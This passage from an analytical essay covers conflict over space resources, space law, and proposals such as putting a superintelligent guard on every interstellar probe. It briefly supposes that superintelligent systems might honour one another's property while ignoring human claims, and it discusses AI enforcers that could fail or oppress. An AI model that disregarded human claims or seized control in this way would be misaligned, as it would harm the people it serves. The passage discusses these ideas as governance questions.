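An attacker would not need giant mirrors, though the reply is right about them. An infrared laser about three centimetres wide, as far away as the Sun, already spreads its beam over an area the size of the Earth, so billions of small lasers would be enough. If they doubled the power the Earth absorbs from sunlight, they would warm it by nearly 50 degrees. Collectors that turned a third of the light into beams would have to cover about three times the area of the Earth's disc. If they weighed a kilogram per square metre, one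 asteroid seven kilometres across would hold enough material to build them. Shooting down a scattered swarm would be much harder than breaking a mirror, and missiles might take months to arrive. Earth's defenders would have a strong advantage only if they noticed the work while it was still small. A faction that stays at home therefore has to watch the whole solar system and be willing to act on what it sees.

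### What abundance can settle

The hopeful view is that there is plenty for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if decision-makers understood how much a well-managed expansion could produce, they would care more about making it go well than about getting a slightly larger share. They add that rising incomes seem to make wars less likely and people more willing to invest in safety. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

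How far a race for space goes depends on what people want from the stars. Suppose two sides can either split 10²¹ stars equally or fight for all of them, with the loser keeping only one. A ruler whose satisfaction rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in stars gets 20.7 units from half of them and 21 from all of them, and so should fight only if the chance of winning is above 98.6 per cent. A ruler who values every star equally should fight whenever the chance is above 50 per cent.

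Most human wants seem limited, since nobody can eat a thousand times as much. But a movement that wants as many happy people as possible, or an AI system built to maximize something, would value the last galaxy as much as the first. Even such rivals could do better by dividing the stars in proportion to their chances of winning than by fighting, since a war destroys some of what they are fighting over. However, abundance does not make this bargain easier, and the weaker side still has to trust the stronger one not to take the rest later.

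Fear also makes people hard to satisfy. A government with all the energy it can use may still worry that a neighbour with a hundred times more could turn the surplus into weapons. Growth makes this worse, since in Davidson's model the gap widens as everyone gets richer. Abundance can calm this fear only if something stops the surplus from being turned into military force.

For abundance to discourage conflict, it also has to reach people. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post, argues that superintelligent systems might respect one another's property but ignore human claims, because humans would not be parties to their agreements. A commenter on the post thinks developers may well build systems that follow their instructions as the company intended, so ownership might survive. Even then, the result may be unattractive. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticizes a plan that would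 turn the wealth people happened to hold before advanced AI into permanent ownership of galaxies, leaving an underclass that would be rich by the standards of 2026. People who expect to be in that class have little reason to keep the peace for the sake of abundance.

### Safe possession and early arrival

If star systems favour the defender, conquest is no longer worthwhile, but arriving first becomes more valuable because the first division of the stars is permanent. In an invented model, two equal rivals race for a star worth 1, and the one that lands second always attacks. The first keeps the star with probability h, so its expected gain is h and the second's is 1 − h. Arriving first is therefore worth 2h − 1 more than arriving second. In the contest model described earlier, each of two equal rivals spends a quarter of what is at stake, which here is (2h − 1)/4.

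| Chance that the first to arrive keeps the star | What the second can expect from attacking | Extra value of arriving first | What each spends on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The change is more abrupt if an attack also uses up resources. When those resources equal a fifth of the star's value, the second side gives up once h passes 80 per cent, and arriving first becomes worth the whole star.

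Secure possession of stars still looks better than insecure possession. If possession is secure, rivals race for each star only once, and the limits that dust and heat put on speed may cap the resources they can usefully put into the race. If nobody can hold a star safely, its owner may have to fight for it repeatedly for as long as it shines. The exception is a race that leads people to sacrifice safety as well as fuel, for example by launching with unreliable AI on board.

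Assigning stars to owners before anyone leaves would remove most of the reason to hurry, while keeping the benefit. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recommends working out in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes over it, because a long delay may need more agreement between governments and companies than they can reach. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2021) argued that firmer property rights would raise investment in space, and estimated that private investment could double in eight years. That is a sensible aim for a young industry, but a rule that gives resources to whoever extracts them first makes the race more intense.

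### What the law says about claims

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred states have joined. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares space to international waters, which no country may claim or control. Article II rules out national appropriation by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, lawyers dispute whether the ban covers only states or also private owners, and whether it covers only territory or also minerals that a company has already dug out. Common Wealth, a left-wing think tank, says that until recently most people read the ban as covering all of these.

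In 2015, Congress allowed US citizens to own the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020 and that dozens of countries have signed, also treat extraction as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty, whose wording has not changed. A United Nations working group has been drafting principles on space resources since 2022 and is due to finish in 2027, so governments in late 2026 still have no common position. *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) described a new agreement between states as unlikely because relations with Russia and China had become so bad.

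The Outer Space Treaty was not written with a Dyson swarm in mind. A company that filled the best orbits around the Sun with collectors could say, without claiming ownership of anything, that it was only using space, as the treaty allows everyone to do. Its rivals would have to argue that so much use amounts to occupation. The Space Review notes that the treaty's drafters assumed states would enter and manage space. They therefore left enforcement to governments, each of which must authorize and supervise its own companies. No international body enforces the treaty, and a state can withdraw with a year's notice. These limits keep the treaty from becoming tyrannical, but they also mean it could not stop a determined government.

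MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a grab for the solar system clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. In How to Make the Future Better, MacAskill suggests small changes that few people would oppose today, such as a clause requiring international agreement for any voyage or claim beyond the solar system. He would also delay large-scale use of space resources. Because nobody yet knows what the right rules are, he wants new agreements to expire unless their members renew them, or to take effect only when a set condition is met, such as the space economy reaching one per cent of the size of Earth's.

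That last trigger could leave very little time. If space industry doubled every six months while the economy on Earth barely grew, it would grow from one per cent of the size of Earth's economy to match it in a little over three years. MacAskill's example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began negotiating a permanent agreement after five years, and that agreement came into force four years later. An agreement on the Sun would need its inspectors and penalties in place before the trigger.

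The most direct way to gain time is to slow AI itself. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. A supplement to the group's plan, *AI 2040*, covers space and briefly suggests how to enforce property rights between stars, an idea other researchers have since developed.

### A guard on every probe

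Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) starts from the difficulty of punishing anyone at a great distance. If one galaxy attacked another, the neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and each would prefer that others dealt with it. Strong defences would protect the neighbours from conquest, but they would also protect a settlement that burned its resources in a race, tortured its inhabitants or tried to trigger vacuum decay.

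Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard. The guard is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts and protects people and property. To stay more powerful than anyone else in the new settlement, the guard would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new AI systems. It would require every departing probe to carry a copy of itself, block launches that broke the rules against racing, and otherwise leave people to govern themselves. It might also enforce contracts between stars and collect taxes for shared projects.

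A guard at each star could stop a first strike before launch, which no distant victim can do. It could also enforce promises after the people who made them were gone, and would let two colonies trade even though neither could see whether the other was keeping its side of the deal.

Forethought says the guards must be ready by the time anyone launches a probe that could win a race or set off a galaxy-wide catastrophe, because a guard sent later might never catch up. Slow probes that cannot copy themselves could launch before then. But the proposal needs every faction to accept a guard, and it does not fully explain who would make them do so. Somebody in the solar system would have to inspect each launch and stop any probe without a guard. The guards could take over enforcement only after the rivals at home had agreed to the rule, or after one of them had become strong enough to impose it.

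Forethought names several ways the scheme could go wrong. If the founders chose bad rules and made them hard to change, people might have to live under them for billions of years, but if the rules were easy to change, somebody could rewrite them for bad ends. The rules would also be hard to write. The supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that defining terms like torture and slavery precisely might take a superintelligence considerable thought. The expansion of the universe would eventually stop updates from reaching distant settlements.

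A shared fault would be more dangerous still, because the same flawed machine would control every settlement. Forethought suggests using different designs, but recognises that this creates another risk. If each design has a one per cent chance of a serious flaw, using only one gives a one per cent chance that the guards fail everywhere. With ten independent designs, failure everywhere is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one design fails rises to about 10 per cent. Ten designs are safer if the danger is a guard that oppresses the people around it, since most settlements would escape, but one design is safer if a single unguarded settlement could destroy everyone.

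The guards would also have to watch people closely, perhaps in every large factory. Forethought says that no present government deserves such power, and that it would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers could not guarantee that a guard would enforce only the narrow list of rules. It hopes that guards could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has separated the galaxies, so that only a small fraction of all lives would be lived under surveillance. Nobody would then be left to prevent mass suffering in the separate galaxies.

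No government has ever been able to give such a guarantee, and a mistake would do unusually great harm. Distance has often protected people from bad rulers. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, once described space as a limitless chance to escape politics on Earth. A guard on every probe would remove that chance for people with good reasons to flee as well as for those who want to burn the galaxy.

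### Limits on power, and a ban on leaving

In a 2026 follow-up to his essay on galaxy-wide dangers, Stone looks for other ways to prevent them. He reasons that catastrophe becomes inevitable only if the settlers are powerful, spread out in large numbers and free to develop different values, so removing any one of these conditions would be enough.

To limit power, Stone suggests a cap on how many stars anyone may own, with an enforcer that holds more than the rest. Members would have to agree to the cap before anyone exceeded it. Settlers could evade it by pooling their stars, and the enforcer could become corrupt or cause the very disaster the cap is meant to prevent. The cap would also be hard to set. If vacuum decay takes as little energy as the best-understood route would require, a limit on stars might not prevent it. Stone also considers leaving enforcement to neighbours, who would join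 forces against anyone who grew too large. This avoids a single ruler, but among billions of settlements some would probably decide the limit was foolish and combine against it.

He thinks it would be easier to stop values from drifting apart, for example by sending the same AI systems everywhere and updating them from a common centre. That centre would then be a single point of failure. Like Ord, he also considers sending only energy-harvesting machines, which would leave no independent powers outside the solar system. Whoever controlled the machines would have to be trustworthy, as nobody else would have the resources to resist. Stone calls detailed planning premature and thinks that making AI systems reliably follow good aims matters more for now.

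Hanson worries about the opposite danger, that a central government might prevent settlement altogether. Such a government could value its control over war, population and technology, and would know that independent colonies would end that control, so its obvious response would be to let nobody leave. It would have to decide before the first capable ship departed. Its police would enforce the ban within the solar system, where light lag is only hours, which is much easier than policing the stars.

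A state can turn away from expansion, as Ming China did when its court ended the voyages that had taken its fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433. Portuguese ships reached India by sea in 1498, so the decision did not stop others for long. A government of the whole solar system might have no outside competitors to force it to reconsider such a decision for hundreds of millions of years, if Hanson and colleagues are right about how far apart expanding civilizations are.

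The ban would also have to be nearly perfect. North Korea is one of the most closely guarded countries in the world, yet more than 30,000 people have reached South Korea from it. A single group that escaped with a self-replicating probe could settle the galaxy without any agreed rules. The guards that Forethought proposes would give a government a reason to let people go, because it would keep control of them after they left. But they would also let a bad government control its subjects at every star they reached.
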